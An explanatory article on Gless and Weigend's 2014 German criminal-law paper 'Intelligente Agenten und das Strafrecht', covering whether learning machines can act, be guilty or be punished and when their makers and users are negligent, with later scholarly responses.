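# Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend, "Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht" (2014)

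## The 2014 article, its authors and the legal terms it uses

*Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (2014), in English "Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law", is a 31-page article by the criminal lawyers Sabine Gless and Thomas Weigend. They ask who, if anyone, is criminally responsible when a learning machine kills or injures someone: the machine itself or the people who built, sold or used it. They analyse the question under German law, with occasional references to Switzerland. Specialists in private law had already begun to discuss liability for such machines, but Gless and Weigend noted that the discussion among criminal lawyers was only beginning (p. 565).

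Gless, whose surname the journal printed as Gleß, has been a full professor of criminal law and criminal procedure in Switzerland since 2005, according to the University of Basel's *About the person* page. Weigend taught the same subjects at the University of Cologne from 1986 to 2016, according to *Thomas Weigend*, published by Duncker & Humblot, his publisher, and he is co-author of a large textbook on the general doctrines of German criminal law. The article was the first in the third issue of volume 126 of the Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft, on pages 561 to 591. Weigend was then one of the journal's seven editors. The journal's readers are specialists, and the article assumes much that a newcomer will not know.

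### The autocomplete case

"Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht" opens with a newspaper headline from September 2012, "Schuld ist der Algorithmus" ("The algorithm is to blame", p. 561). The story concerned Bettina Wulff, wife of the former German president Christian Wulff. When people typed her name into Google, the search box suggested adding words such as "escort", steering them towards unfounded claims about her past. Her lawyer filed a complaint against the company in Hamburg, as Lichtenberg reported in *Wulff vs. Google* (2012).

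Nobody at Google had picked the words, which is what interested Gleß and Weigend. The company had set general rules for handling queries, and its software applied them to the search behaviour of millions of users, working out each completion without a human decision (p. 561). *Schuld* is the everyday German word for blame, but also the technical term for the guilt without which German courts may not punish. In the technical sense, no court in 2012 would have accepted the headline's claim.

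In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court in civil and criminal matters, ruled in a separate civil case that Google did no wrong merely by developing and using autocomplete software. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's account of the judgment, a search engine operator has no general duty to check suggestions in advance, but once someone reports a violation of their rights, it must prevent further ones. This approach places the blame on a human failure to act after a warning. It does not cover harm that occurs before any warning, which is what people will care about when the harm is a death rather than a slur.

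### Three kinds of machine

Computer scientists disagree about what makes a machine an intelligent agent, much as they disagree about intelligence (p. 562). Gleß and Weigend therefore offer lawyers a classification that sorts machines by their technical make-up, in effect by how much the developer has decided in advance.

In simple data processing, as in a pocket calculator, the developer fully determines which inputs the device accepts and what it does with them. An open system, such as a robot lawn mower, takes in varied data through sensors but handles them by rules that the developer has permanently fixed. An intelligent system takes in large quantities of data, interprets them by looking for patterns and reacts on its own. It also stores its interpretations, so that earlier experience feeds into later decisions (pp. 562–563).

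Gless and Weigend call machines of this last kind "intelligent agents", citing the standard textbook on artificial intelligence by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The class includes search engines, programs that read the news and trade shares on it, surgical robots, drones and self-driving cars (p. 562). A search engine qualifies because it stores queries, suggests the most frequent combinations and records which ones users accept. A self-driving car has to cross a busy junction among human drivers (p. 563). Most of these machines will never physically hurt anyone, and the legal analysis relies far more on the car as an example than on the search engine with which the article begins.

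Gleß and Weigend use one word, *Betreiber* ("operator"), for the people behind the agent. A footnote extends it well beyond its ordinary meaning to include makers, programmers, designers, sellers and responsible users (p. 580, n. 80). Using one term makes it easy to forget, when discussing what "the operator" should have foreseen, that the programmer of a car's vision system and the commuter who owns the car know very different things about it and can prevent very different accidents.

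### Useful because it learns, and unpredictable for the same reason

The article's legal argument depends on a premise about learning. It uses "learning" broadly, to mean that an agent adapts its behaviour to the information it has gathered (p. 563). An online shop's recommendation system learns in a modest way by continually evaluating what a customer likes and dislikes and comparing the results with other customers' data (p. 564).

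The stakes are higher with a driverless car. Its developer cannot say for certain how it will react in a particular traffic situation, and cannot fully reconstruct its individual "decisions" afterwards. An engineer may discover only after a series of accidents that the car misses right-of-way signs in certain light or weather (p. 564).

Gleß and Weigend trace this unpredictability to two causes. An agent may face a situation for which nobody programmed a suitable response, or it may act on its own "experience", as when a car misreads an unclear road sign because it resembles signs the car has encountered before (p. 564). In both cases, the agent is carrying out the task people gave it under conditions they did not plan for. People want agents for this ability, and the lack of control comes with it (pp. 564–565).

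This claim is stronger than the familiar one that new technology has defects. A careful maker can, in principle, find and remove a defect. But if danger and benefit have the same source, a law that ruled out the danger altogether would also rule out the product.

The article itself puts "decisions" and "experience" in quotation marks because people readily attribute human motives to a machine that behaves a little like a person. Computer scientists call this the Eliza effect, after a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist. Gleß and Weigend give the example of an online shop that tells a customer it is sorry not to have found the right offer. Some customers may take this for sympathy, although a very simple automatic process produces the message (p. 565).

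One of the article's technical claims is now out of date. In 2014 Gleß and Weigend wrote that intelligent agents, unlike people, could not readily apply a rule to new situations by analogy or "intuition". In their example, if Google had barred autocomplete from linking a certain name to "prostitution" or "escort service", the system would not simply have inferred that "call girl" and "red light" were also barred (p. 563). They qualified this in a footnote, saying that even simple software agents could learn some transfer, for instance through a link to another agent (p. 563, n. 13).

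The example fairly described the search software of its day. It does not fit the language models of 2026, which learn from enormous amounts of text how words are used in relation to each other. If someone tells such a model to keep a person's name away from any suggestion of prostitution, it will usually avoid "call girl" too, without a list of synonyms.

Much of the argument holds without the example. One reason programmed instructions could never prepare an agent for everything was that agents could not extend rules, and that reason largely no longer applies. The other reason, that agents learn, still does. A system that extends a rule by itself also determines how far the rule reaches, and its developer may be no better able to foresee the result in a given case than the developer of a system that takes every rule literally.

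### How German law builds a crime

German lawyers examine a crime in three steps, always in the same order. Take an engineer whose self-driving car has hit a cyclist.

They look first at the offence definition (*Tatbestand*), the statute's description of the forbidden conduct. Negligent bodily injury requires an injured person and someone whose careless conduct caused the injury. Causation alone is too broad a test, since the engineer's parents also caused the accident in the sense that without them there would have been no engineer. Courts and scholars therefore also require objective attribution (*objektive Zurechnung*), meaning that the result must count as this person's doing.

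The second step is unlawfulness (*Rechtswidrigkeit*). Conduct that fits the offence definition is unlawful unless a justification applies. For example, someone who breaks an attacker's arm in self-defence fulfils the definition of bodily injury but acts lawfully. German lawyers call conduct a wrong (*Unrecht*) if it fits the offence definition and is unlawful.

The last step is guilt (*Schuld*), which concerns whether a person can be legally blamed for a wrongful act. According to Gleß and Weigend, the offender must have been able to recognise that the conduct was wrong and must have had a reasonable chance of avoiding it (p. 566). A ten-year-old, or an adult with severe delusions, can therefore commit a wrongful act without being guilty.

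When Gleß and Weigend argue for sparing some operators, they insist that the limit on liability concerns whether the conduct is wrong, not the operator's individual guilt (p. 584, n. 93). On this view, an operator covered by the limit has done nothing wrong and needs no excuse.

The distinction between intent (*Vorsatz*) and negligence (*Fahrlässigkeit*) applies across the categories of this scheme. A person acts with intent if they aim at the forbidden result or know that it will come about. They also act with intent if they know that the agent may cause a particular harm in its planned use and accept this (p. 589). A person acts negligently if they could have foreseen the result and failed to take the care needed to avoid it (p. 580). In one of the article's drone examples, a commander who sends a drone to kill civilians kills them intentionally. In another, a drone meant for a military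 target malfunctions, leaves its route and kills civilians, so only negligence can be considered (p. 580).

The German Criminal Code punishes negligence only where a provision expressly makes it an offence. It punishes negligent killing and bodily injury, but not negligent insult, defamation or ordinary damage to property. Gless and Weigend name the destruction of property among the harms an agent might cause (p. 565), but if a robot wrecks a parked car because its maker was careless, the maker will usually face civil liability and no criminal charge. Much the same is true of the autocomplete case, unless somebody at the company knew of the suggestions and left them in place.

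The guilt principle, which forbids punishment without guilt, has constitutional rank. The Federal Constitutional Court derives it from human dignity and has held that even a constitutional amendment cannot alter it (p. 573, n. 55). The German parliament therefore could not pass a law to jail robot makers who were not at fault, however serious the accident, even though civil law often makes the keeper of a dangerous thing pay for harm without fault.

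Gless, Silverman and Weigend argued in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that Germany is a demanding place to ask whether criminal law can accommodate robots. German doctrine still has roots in nineteenth-century idealist philosophy, and the country has so far declined to hold even corporations criminally liable, which American courts have done for more than a hundred years. They reasoned that if a legal system can accommodate robots under those conditions, legal systems elsewhere should be able to do the same (p. 415 of the English article).

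### Plan, conclusion and spread

The 2014 article has two main parts. The first is about whether the agent itself can act, bear guilt and be punished (pp. 566–579). The second is about the human being behind the machine and, after a short discussion of intent, mostly covers negligence (pp. 579–588).

Gleß and Weigend conclude that punishing intelligent agents will remain a thought experiment for the foreseeable future (p. 589). People who deliberately use an agent to commit a crime are liable like anyone who uses a tool. Careless operators are also liable in principle, but criminal law should limit this liability to the extent that the agent's benefit to society justifies its risks, preferably under rules set by statute or regulation for each type of machine (pp. 590–591). Gleß and Weigend acknowledge that some injured people would then have nobody to hold criminally responsible, and that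 the law would in effect define them as victims of non-human conduct (p. 590).

A Serbian translation of the 2014 article, *Inteligentni agenti i krivično pravo*, appeared in the journal CRIMEN in 2015. In 2016 Gless and Weigend joined Emily Silverman, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law in Freiburg, to write the English article on self-driving cars, which compares German and US law. It also illustrates the premise about learning by describing a self-driving car as partly the product of an engineer and partly "a self-taught machine" (p. 414). Chinese and Turkish versions of the English article followed in 2017, according to the publication list of the University of Basel (2026).

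Also in 2016, Gless and the Basel legal philosopher Kurt Seelmann edited *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, a volume of papers from two meetings at their university. It extended the subject to civil liability, insurance and the Roman law rules that held slaveholders liable for harm their slaves caused. Two chapters discuss whether intelligent agents qualify as persons and reach different conclusions.

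In their introduction, Gless and Seelmann also define intelligent agents more loosely than the 2014 article did. They describe them as data-processing systems of varying complexity that take in information from their surroundings, process it and react without further human influence to fulfil a given task (p. 11 of the volume). The definition no longer mentions learning, although learning comes up again a few pages later. Read literally, the new wording would include a robot lawn mower that follows fixed rules, which raises few of the difficulties that learning machines pose for criminal law.

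## Can an intelligent agent itself be guilty and be punished?

Gleß and Weigend observe that lawmakers wrote criminal law for human beings, and ask whether it could also apply to machines (p. 566). For it to apply, a machine would have to count as a person, act in the legal sense and bear guilt, and a court would need a way to punish it. In their view, no machine of 2014 met all these requirements, though they repeatedly say that a later one might.

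### The rooster of Basel

In 1474, a court in Basel tried a rooster for laying an egg. People feared that a basilisk, a legendary monster, would hatch from it, and the rooster was executed. European courts continued to try animals into the early modern period, and some of the animals had defence lawyers and were held in pre-trial detention (p. 566, n. 24).

Historians still argue about the motives for the animal trials. Some trials may have grown out of farmers' right to kill stray livestock that did damage. Others may have been attempts to ward off the devil. Retribution may have played a part too. In medieval belief, God had made animals to serve, so an animal that broke out of this role deserved punishment as a human sinner did, and the penalty restored the order of the world (p. 567). The trials ended with the Enlightenment and the spread of theories that justify punishment by the crimes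 it prevents.

Gleß and Weigend conclude from this history only that guilt was not always reserved for humans. If the retributive explanation is right, courts punished animals because people believed that animals had duties, and nobody had to show that a rooster understood them. Gleß and Weigend do not draw this implication. Two critics of the article later argued that robots could become guilty in a similar way.

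### Personhood and action

Gleß and Weigend turn to philosophy to explain what separates a person from a machine. John Locke, writing in 1690, tied personhood to consciousness of one's own past, which lets people recognise earlier actions as theirs and answer for them. He called such a being an "intelligent Agent", a coincidence that Gleß and Weigend note (p. 569, n. 37). Immanuel Kant held that a rational, self-aware being sees itself as subject only to laws that its own reason has set, and can therefore say of every unlawful act that it could have refrained from it. Since people cannot help seeing themselves as responsible in this way, others may hold them responsible too (p. 569). In a tradition that goes back to Hegel, a "person" is instead a human being considered as a possible bearer of rights and duties in society.

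According to Gless and Weigend, a machine meets neither Kant's nor Hegel's definition of a person. It may learn and make decisions that nobody foresaw, but it cannot be aware of its own freedom, let alone understand itself as a bearer of rights and duties (pp. 569–570). This argument works better with Kant's definition than with Hegel's. A newborn child has rights without understanding that it has them, so Hegel's definition alone does not explain why a machine would need to understand its status.

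Gless and Weigend limit their conclusion to the technology of the time and to the German philosophical tradition that still supplies the basic concepts of criminal law (p. 570). They also wonder whether robots will soon seem any more remote-controlled than people, whose supposedly free decisions result from an impenetrable mix of genes, upbringing and surroundings (p. 568).

Whether an intelligent agent can act depends on which theory of action a lawyer prefers. The older "causal" theory counts any willed movement of the body as an action. It excludes little more than uncontrollable reflexes and cases in which someone uses another person's body as an object, as when A throws B at C (p. 571). A vacuum cleaner is an object in the same way as B, but a learning robot can act in this minimal sense because no human controls it from moment to moment. A search engine has no body to move, so calling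 its output an action would stretch the concept (p. 571, n. 48).

Supporters of the "final" theory, among them Hans Welzel, define an action as the expression of a will directed at an end. An armed drone can identify a target and determine on its own how to attack it, but someone else chose the end. To set its own ends, it would have to recognise what it was doing and know that this could affect people's lives (p. 572). Gleß and Weigend conclude that whether a machine can act depends on how lawyers define "action". The more self-aware goal-setting the definition requires, the fewer machines will meet it (pp. 572–573).

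Gerhard Seher is stricter. In a chapter of the 2016 volume that Gless and Seelmann edited, he argues that behaviour is an action only if whoever does it could at least potentially understand legal norms (p. 49 of the volume). This does not require free will, since a mind can understand a command even if all its states have prior causes. He argues that legal rules reach a machine only through its programmer. If the Federal Court of Justice changed the distance drivers must keep when overtaking, a human would have to write the new rule into the car's program (p. 50). In his view, machines will be unable to act in this sense until someone teaches them to read and to follow the television news with understanding (p. 51).

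The overtaking rule was a safe example in 2016, but a language model of 2026 can read the judgment, state the new distance and apply it to a case. Seher could answer that processing a text is different from understanding a command. But the overtaking rule would then no longer illustrate the difference, and he would need to explain what understanding involves beyond reading a norm and following it.

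### Guilt and the delivery drone

In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice held that the law may blame offenders because human beings have a disposition to free, responsible and moral self-determination and, once morally mature, can decide for the law and against wrongdoing (p. 573). Machines don't fit this description, and some brain researchers doubt that humans do. Gleß and Weigend think that the dispute over free will matters little here. Criminal lawyers had already largely accepted that a court which "finds" guilt is applying the expectations people have of one another, not describing the offender's neurons (p. 574).

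Supporters of the functional concept of guilt, above all the criminal law scholar Günther Jakobs, take this idea furthest. In their view, society ascribes guilt to whoever it identifies as responsible for the conflict behind a crime. They hold that people ascribe even free will to each other, so that they can live together as free persons (pp. 574–575). If guilt comes from ascription, society could in principle ascribe it to a machine.

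Gless and Weigend partly accept this reasoning. They argue that society cannot ascribe guilt at will without endangering the social function of criminal law. To be guilty, an agent must be able to judge itself and its earlier decisions by ethical standards or, in everyday language, to have a good or a bad conscience. Without this ability, it cannot answer a moral reproach or take part in an ethical dialogue. The state may protect the public from such a being, as it does from a wild animal or a person with severe delusions, but may not punish it (p. 575).

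Gless and Weigend test the idea on a parcel delivery drone. The drone has to reach the customer by 5 p.m. while respecting noise limits and people's privacy. Its programmers therefore give it detailed rules, such as not flying low over hospitals or penthouse flats. It receives bonus points for following the rules and penalty points for breaking them, with more penalty points for more serious breaches (p. 576). If it saves time by flying over two hospitals, it receives a heavy penalty, which should lead it to choose a longer, quieter route next time (p. 576, n. 69).

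Gleß and Weigend accept that people could call the drone guilty of the first flight, but they ask whether this would help settle the conflict between fast delivery and the patients' need for rest. They think it would help only if a complex points system did for the machine what ethical self-assessment and self-control do for a human being. The law would then have to relax its rule that offenders must be able to understand that they are doing wrong. It would be enough for the agent to recognise conduct as undesirable and therefore rate it negatively "internally" (pp. 576–577).

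The condition is hard to meet, but even a crude drone of this kind satisfies the relaxed rule, because it registers the hospital route as undesirable and deducts points for it. The drone will still fly over the hospital whenever a punctual delivery earns more points than the noise loses. A person with a conscience can also ask whether the deduction is the right size, and may take the longer route even when no points are at stake. Gless and Weigend do not say how complex the points system would have to be to do the same job as a conscience.

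In 2014, machine ethics, the attempt to give robots an ethically grounded set of rules, was in its infancy. Gless and Weigend expected it to stay difficult because ethical decisions are so hard to formalise (p. 577). They still found it quite conceivable that future agents would acquire at least something analogous to the human ability to judge one's own conduct morally (p. 579).

### Punishing something that cannot take it as punishment

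Even if a machine could be guilty, punishing it would require that it have the capacity for punishment (*Straffähigkeit*), the ability to experience a sanction as censure for its own conduct. Gleß and Weigend argue that a fine would not punish a machine, because it owns nothing, or at least cannot understand that it owns anything. The operator or a liability fund would pay. Destroying or completely reprogramming a robot looks like a death penalty, but it does not affect the robot as death affects a human being, as long as the robot has no will to survive. Only human onlookers can understand the destruction as a rebuke (p. 578). The state could still scrap a robot that had got out of control, and Gleß and Weigend would even consider making this a criminal sanction against the owner (p. 589).

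Seher also expects that destroying a machine would not give the injured or the bereaved any sense that justice had been done (p. 59 of the volume). He concedes that a sanction might make the machine obey the law in future, which is one recognised aim of punishment. But because the machine would not know that it had been punished, he concludes that people can reprogram such systems or shut them down, but cannot punish them (pp. 59–60).

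### Is the capacity to reflect itself an ascription?

Simmler and Markwalder, two criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, made the main objection to the article, first in German in 2017 and then in a revised English version, *Guilty Robots?* (2018). They argue that Gleß and Weigend cling to a traditional idea of the person. Courts cannot observe free will, and Simmler and Markwalder say the same of consciousness and the capacity to reflect. People attribute these capacities to one another, and the law relies on those attributions. So for a machine to be guilty, people would have to start treating it as someone who owes obedience to norms, but it would not first have to acquire some inner property.

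Simmler and Markwalder draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and on Jakobs to distinguish two ways people react to disappointment. When a car fails to start on cold mornings, its owner learns to expect less of it. When a driver runs a red light, other people still expect drivers to stop, and punishing the driver confirms that they are right to. Simmler and Markwalder call this second kind of expectation normative, and they see protecting such expectations as the function of criminal law. At present, people lower their expectations of a faulty robot, as they do with the car. If they came to insist that robots obey the law, and if a robot's offence would shake confidence in the norm unless someone responded to it, then robots could be guilty in the same sense as people.

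Under this theory, lawyers cannot declare a robot guilty at will. Simmler and Markwalder agree that no robot of their day qualified. Some lawyers have proposed the status of an "electronic person" so that robots could owe damages. Creating it would not help in criminal law, where such a status could only follow from a change in how people see robots. Simmler and Markwalder see a sign that this change may be coming in a British study where people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings. This is weak evidence, because people can be polite to a robot without expecting it to obey the criminal code.

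They also reject the capacity for punishment as a requirement. They argue that punishment works mainly as a public symbol, whatever its effect on the person punished. If punishment made sense only when it affected offenders, the justification for the existing system would already be in doubt, because criminologists disagree about whether punishment deters them.

Weigend replied in 2024 in *Forms of Robot Liability*. He called their argument probably the most sophisticated so far for the criminal responsibility of robots, and he conceded that a claim about the future can hardly be disproved (p. 76). But he wrote that "criminal sanctions" would be an old-fashioned name in the world they describe, because the term relies on censure, moral blame and retribution (p. 77). Retributive punishment presupposes that robots can in some way feel punished and connect what happens to them with something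 they did wrong. Today's robots cannot, though he allowed that their "grandchildren" might (p. 78).

Weigend answers only part of the objection. He gives a good reason to think that a purely symbolic sanction against an unfeeling robot would differ from punishment as people have known it. But he does not show the disputed point, that the capacity to reflect is a fact about the offender and not just something others ascribe to the offender.

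He also mentions survey research in which a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, even though many of them know that punishment cannot achieve its usual purposes with robots (p. 75). This counts against Seher's confidence that the public would see only a broken machine. It is less clear whether the research helps Simmler and Markwalder, because respondents may expect robots to respect the law, or they may simply be angry and want something to suffer for the harm.

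In their chapter of the 2016 volume, Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona of the University of Bern reach a conclusion favourable to machine guilt that does not depend entirely on public attitudes. They keep the required capacities but define them modestly. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they call a system an agent if one can systematically explain and predict its behaviour by attributing goals and beliefs to it (p. 65 of the volume). According to Gless and Seelmann's introduction, Erhardt and Mona also argue that an object is conscious if it feels like something to be that object, and that artificial systems are not far from meeting common criteria of personhood such as memory and wishes about one's own wishes. They add that lawyers should not use metaphysics to set the bar unreasonably high, partly because artificial intelligence might otherwise suffer (p. 14).

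Erhardt and Mona therefore hold that at least future systems can be criminally responsible (p. 65). Their standard for consciousness, though it sounds low, would be hard to apply in court because an outsider cannot observe whether it feels like something to be a given machine.

### Recent books for and against machine guilt

Most of the recent German-language monographs reach the same result as Gleß and Weigend. Spilgies's book review *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* (2026) lists six titles from 2021 to 2025 that reject the criminal responsibility of AI both under present law and as a reform. One is by Simmler, who had earlier helped argue that robots could be guilty. On the other side, Spilgies names Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* (2025), which argues for a separate criminal law for machines, and the book under review, a University of Kiel doctoral thesis published in 2025.

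Quarck wants "strong" AI, meaning systems with human-level abilities, to be recognised as an electronic person and to be punishable under either the existing criminal code or a special one. He worries that offences by machines would otherwise go unanswered and that public trust in the law would erode. He agrees with Simmler and Markwalder that society ascribes will and guilt, but insists that the machine must also have real cognitive abilities. Otherwise, he warns, the Eliza effect alone could turn any object into a legal person.

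Spilgies objects that Quarck makes a category mistake by describing intelligence, intention and guilt as social ascriptions but then treating them as inner states that an observer can infer from behaviour and might even measure with an IQ test. Spilgies holds that a writer has to choose one of the two approaches.

Spilgies's second objection concerns the supposed need to punish. A robot's offence can damage trust in a norm only if people already see the robot as capable of defying it. Spilgies objects that Quarck assumes this without proving it, and that the same reasoning could justify punishing small children. He also points out that Quarck changes his description of the machine to suit the argument. Quarck treats it as programmable to calm fears of disaster, as undetermined to establish guilt, and as programmable again when he praises reprogramming as a highly effective punishment. At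 the end of the book, Quarck himself doubts whether a sanction against AI would be criminal punishment, and suggests preventive measures or a new kind of sanction instead. If Spilgies reports this fairly, Quarck has given up the central claim of his thesis.

The charge of a category mistake could also be made against Gleß and Weigend, who say that society ascribes guilt but also require a real capacity for ethical reflection. Here Spilgies seems too strict, because a status can be created by society and still depend on facts. The state decides who counts as a licensed driver, for example, but makes the licence depend on eyesight. German courts do something similar when they ask a psychiatrist whether a defendant was able to understand that the act was wrong. The problem with Quarck's argument is that he uses the ascription as evidence that the inner state exists, which Gleß and Weigend don't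 do.

Gless and Weigend's position is coherent if they have a good reason for the condition, and they offer two reasons. The first is a prediction that criminal law would lose its social function if society ascribed guilt arbitrarily. This prediction would be wrong if the public came to be satisfied with punishing machines, a future that Simmler and Markwalder describe. The second reason is better, because a reproach requires someone who can answer it, whatever the public thinks.

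The article is less consistent about what the machine must be able to do. For guilt, Gleß and Weigend would accept something that merely functions like a conscience. For punishment, they first demand that the machine feel the penalty as a penalty (p. 578), but a page later they require only that it can associate certain outward changes with moral disapproval of its conduct (p. 579). A language model comes close to meeting the second requirement, since it can already explain that people who shut a system down after misconduct may mean it as a rebuke. But if the machine has to feel the rebuke, nobody knows how to test for that, and a machine might meet their standard for guilt while no court could ever establish that it was capable of being punished.

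## When are the people behind the machine negligent?

A court that cannot punish an agent can still punish the people behind it. The case is simple when they act with intent. Someone who programs a self-driving car to run over cyclists commits the offence directly, using the car as a tool, however intelligent it is (pp. 579–580). Another example Gleß and Weigend give is the "Google bomb", in which people create masses of links to distort the search results for a web page (p. 580, n. 79).

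Gless and Weigend expect unintended harm to be far more common than intended harm. In their example, a self-driving car cannot properly read a slightly dirty give-way sign, fails to yield to a cyclist and injures them (p. 581). The operator (their term for everyone from the programmer to the responsible user) may then be guilty of negligent bodily injury if the injury was foreseeable and the operator took too little care.

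### Foreseeing a dirty sign

The maker will probably answer that the car processed its data on its own, so nobody could have foreseen this mistake. According to Gless and Weigend, the car's independence could support two opposite conclusions: that the operator of such a machine can never be negligent, because nobody can predict how it will interpret its data, or that anyone who puts it on the road must expect anything, so every kind of harm is foreseeable in principle (p. 581).

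Gless and Weigend choose the stricter conclusion and compare the operator to a zoo director who lets a tiger out. If the tiger bites a passer-by, the director cannot plead that wild animals are unpredictable (pp. 581–582), because that is why the tiger had to be caged. They add that if operators could use this excuse, nobody would answer for the cyclist's injury, and they consider this diffusion of responsibility unacceptable (p. 582). This second argument gives a reason to want someone to be liable, but it does not show that anyone could have foreseen the accident.

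Gless and Weigend openly acknowledge a drawback of their conclusion, which is that foreseeability no longer protects any operator if all conceivable harm counts as foreseeable (p. 582). The tiger comparison also makes the step to that conclusion look easier than it is. A loose tiger poses one well-known danger, so the director can picture the attack in advance, but a carmaker may know only that one of many thousands of cars will eventually hurt somebody somehow.

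The Hanover criminal lawyer Susanne Beck raises this point in *Die Diffusion strafrechtlicher Verantwortlichkeit durch Digitalisierung und Lernende Systeme* (2020). As systems become more autonomous, it becomes more certain that they will eventually injure someone, and harder to predict how. Lawyers will therefore have to decide whether a defendant must have been able to foresee the specific circumstances, causal links and injuries, or only the abstract possibility of hurting people (p. 46). Beck leaves the question open, but warns that requiring only the second would expose anyone who makes or uses such systems to a very high risk of punishment. She wants courts to consider how probable, large and concrete the harm was.

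Bijan Fateh-Moghadam takes a firmer position in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht* (2019), requiring that the individual defendant could have foreseen and avoided the course of events leading to the harm (pp. 883–884).

German courts have usually taken a middle course, asking whether the defendant could foresee the result and, in broad outline, how it came about. By that standard, the maker in the give-way sign example could foresee the harm, because road signs get dirty and a car that relies on cameras has to read them anyway. The maker need not have foreseen this sign at this junction. Gleß and Weigend could therefore have found the maker negligent in their own example without treating every conceivable harm as foreseeable.

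Beck's objection matters more in unusual cases, such as one she describes. A taxi driver watches a film while the car drives itself. The sensors fail because of sunlight on the white tarpaulin of a lorry standing across the road, which the programmer had not thought of. The car hits the lorry, bounces off and badly injures a pedestrian on the pavement (p. 42).

*Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a volume that Gless edited with Helena Whalen-Bridge, describes an earlier, similar accident in May 2016, in which a car's sensors reportedly failed to distinguish a large white truck from a bright sky. A programmer might have called this unforeseeable in April 2016, but hardly a year later. What a careful person can foresee thus depends partly on past accidents, which makes the maker's duties after the sale especially important.

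### From leather spray to learning cars

The duty of care ordinarily follows from foreseeability, so a person who can see that an act may injure someone should normally not do it (p. 582). For dangerous products, the courts have developed stricter and more detailed rules, largely borrowed from civil law. The leading case is the *Lederspray* ruling of 1990. Customers of a leather spray company had reported breathing problems, some serious, and its managers had decided against a recall. The Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions for bodily injury even though nobody had identified the harmful ingredient.

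Under these rules, makers may sell only products whose safety matches the state of science and technology, and must test them adequately first. After the sale, they must keep monitoring customer reports. If unexpected harm or risks appear, they must warn people and, where necessary, recall the product (p. 582). For the car, this means testing its sign recognition with dirt, rain and low sun before launch, and investigating when the first customer reports a missed sign. If the maker does nothing and another cyclist is hurt, the failure to act can itself be a crime (p. 585).

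The duty to keep monitoring a product does not depend on any earlier wrongdoing, such as an unlawful sale. It arises because the operator has created an increased risk for the public, partly for profit (pp. 585–586). Gless and colleagues call this a dormant duty, which takes effect when reports of harmful incidents arrive (p. 434, n. 72). It suits learning machines well because a car that continues to learn, unlike a can of leather spray, may have changed substantially a year after the sale.

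The 2016 English article states more clearly that a producer who knows of the risk and fails to react may be guilty of intentional bodily injury or homicide (p. 428). The same misread sign could therefore be a blameless accident at first, negligence once the maker has ignored reports it should have followed up, and an intentional crime if the maker understands the danger and accepts it.

American law is less demanding here. According to Gless and colleagues, more than thirty states recognise some duties after a sale, but courts have repeatedly refused to require manufacturers to update their products. Criminal negligence also requires a gross deviation from reasonable care (p. 429). The lack of a duty to update is a large gap when a manufacturer could correct a car's sign recognition with new software.

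Fateh-Moghadam, drawing on work by a lawyer named Yuan, writes that developers may be careless by choosing an unsuitable model, selecting poor training data or evaluating the safety of the results badly (p. 884). If the maker trained the car only on pictures of clean signs, a prosecutor can point to that decision, even if nobody can reconstruct the car's own "decision" at the junction. This partly answers the worry that learning machines leave no human mistake to find.

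But the prosecutor must also prove that careful training would have prevented the injury, which is difficult with a neural network whose workings are largely opaque. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf has therefore proposed an offence of marketing dangerous AI systems without sufficient safeguards. An injury would have to occur before anyone could be punished, but prosecutors would not have to prove that the missing safeguards caused it. Fateh-Moghadam objects that causation is often hard to prove in cases against doctors too, and that nobody considers the resulting acquittals intolerable (p. 885). The objection seems right for the dirty sign, where engineers could at least test whether a better-trained system reads the recorded images.

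Whether the person in the car is negligent is a separate question. Fateh-Moghadam holds that anyone who uses a learning system must first ask whether they may delegate the task to it, and then continually check that it does the task properly. They are not entitled to trust it as they would a responsible colleague. Fateh-Moghadam compares the system to an animal, which a Bavarian court in 1987 called a source of danger because reason does not guide its behaviour (p. 886).

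Beck thinks that a comprehensive duty to check would defeat the purpose of handing over the task. Staying alert is also harder for someone who has been passive for a long time (p. 46). She cites an estimate that drivers supervising a largely autonomous car need 6 to 26 seconds to take over in an emergency (p. 43). If that is right, a driver who notices the cyclist at the junction will usually take over too late. Beck has the better argument for cars sold on the promise that drivers can stop paying attention. Fateh-Moghadam's rule makes more sense for a care home that leaves a robot alone with patients, since the home can choose the robot's tasks and inspect its work.

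Prosecutors may still find it easier to pursue the person in the car. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was allegedly streaming television. Investigators found failings by both the driver and the company, but prosecutors dropped the case against Uber and later charged the driver, as *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* reports.

### How much danger may a useful machine create?

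If makers can foresee every kind of harm and must avoid all foreseeable harm, they could never sell some learning machines, because no amount of testing makes these machines fully controllable. Gless and Weigend want to avoid this result, and argue that the law of negligence cannot oblige people to give up every action that might be risky. If society wants these machines, it has to reduce the care it demands, by weighing the risks against the benefits (p. 583). German lawyers call a danger that people may create on such grounds a permitted risk.

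They argue that the reduction is fair because society benefits from the innovation and so should not use criminal law to shift the unavoidable risk entirely onto the operator (p. 583). The weakness in this argument is that members of society don't benefit equally. The maker is paid for the car and the passenger gets a ride, but an injured cyclist may get no benefit. Beck deals with this better by separating people who choose to take part, and can decide what danger to accept, from bystanders who never agreed to deal with the system. For Beck, the permitted risk is lower where a system endangers bystanders (p. 47).

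Gless and Weigend argue that a risk can be permitted only if it remains after careful design, thorough testing and continuous monitoring. How much effort operators must make depends on how useful the agent is and how serious the harm could be (p. 584).

This test favours self-driving cars because they promise great benefits to individuals and to traffic as a whole. After sufficient testing, a maker may be allowed to sell one even if, in rare cases, it has stopped suddenly in an unplanned situation. Toy makers deserve less tolerance because toys add less social value. The test is strictest for armed drones because they can do grave damage and Gleß and Weigend also rate their social value as low (pp. 584–585). They give no argument for that rating, which a defence ministry would dispute.

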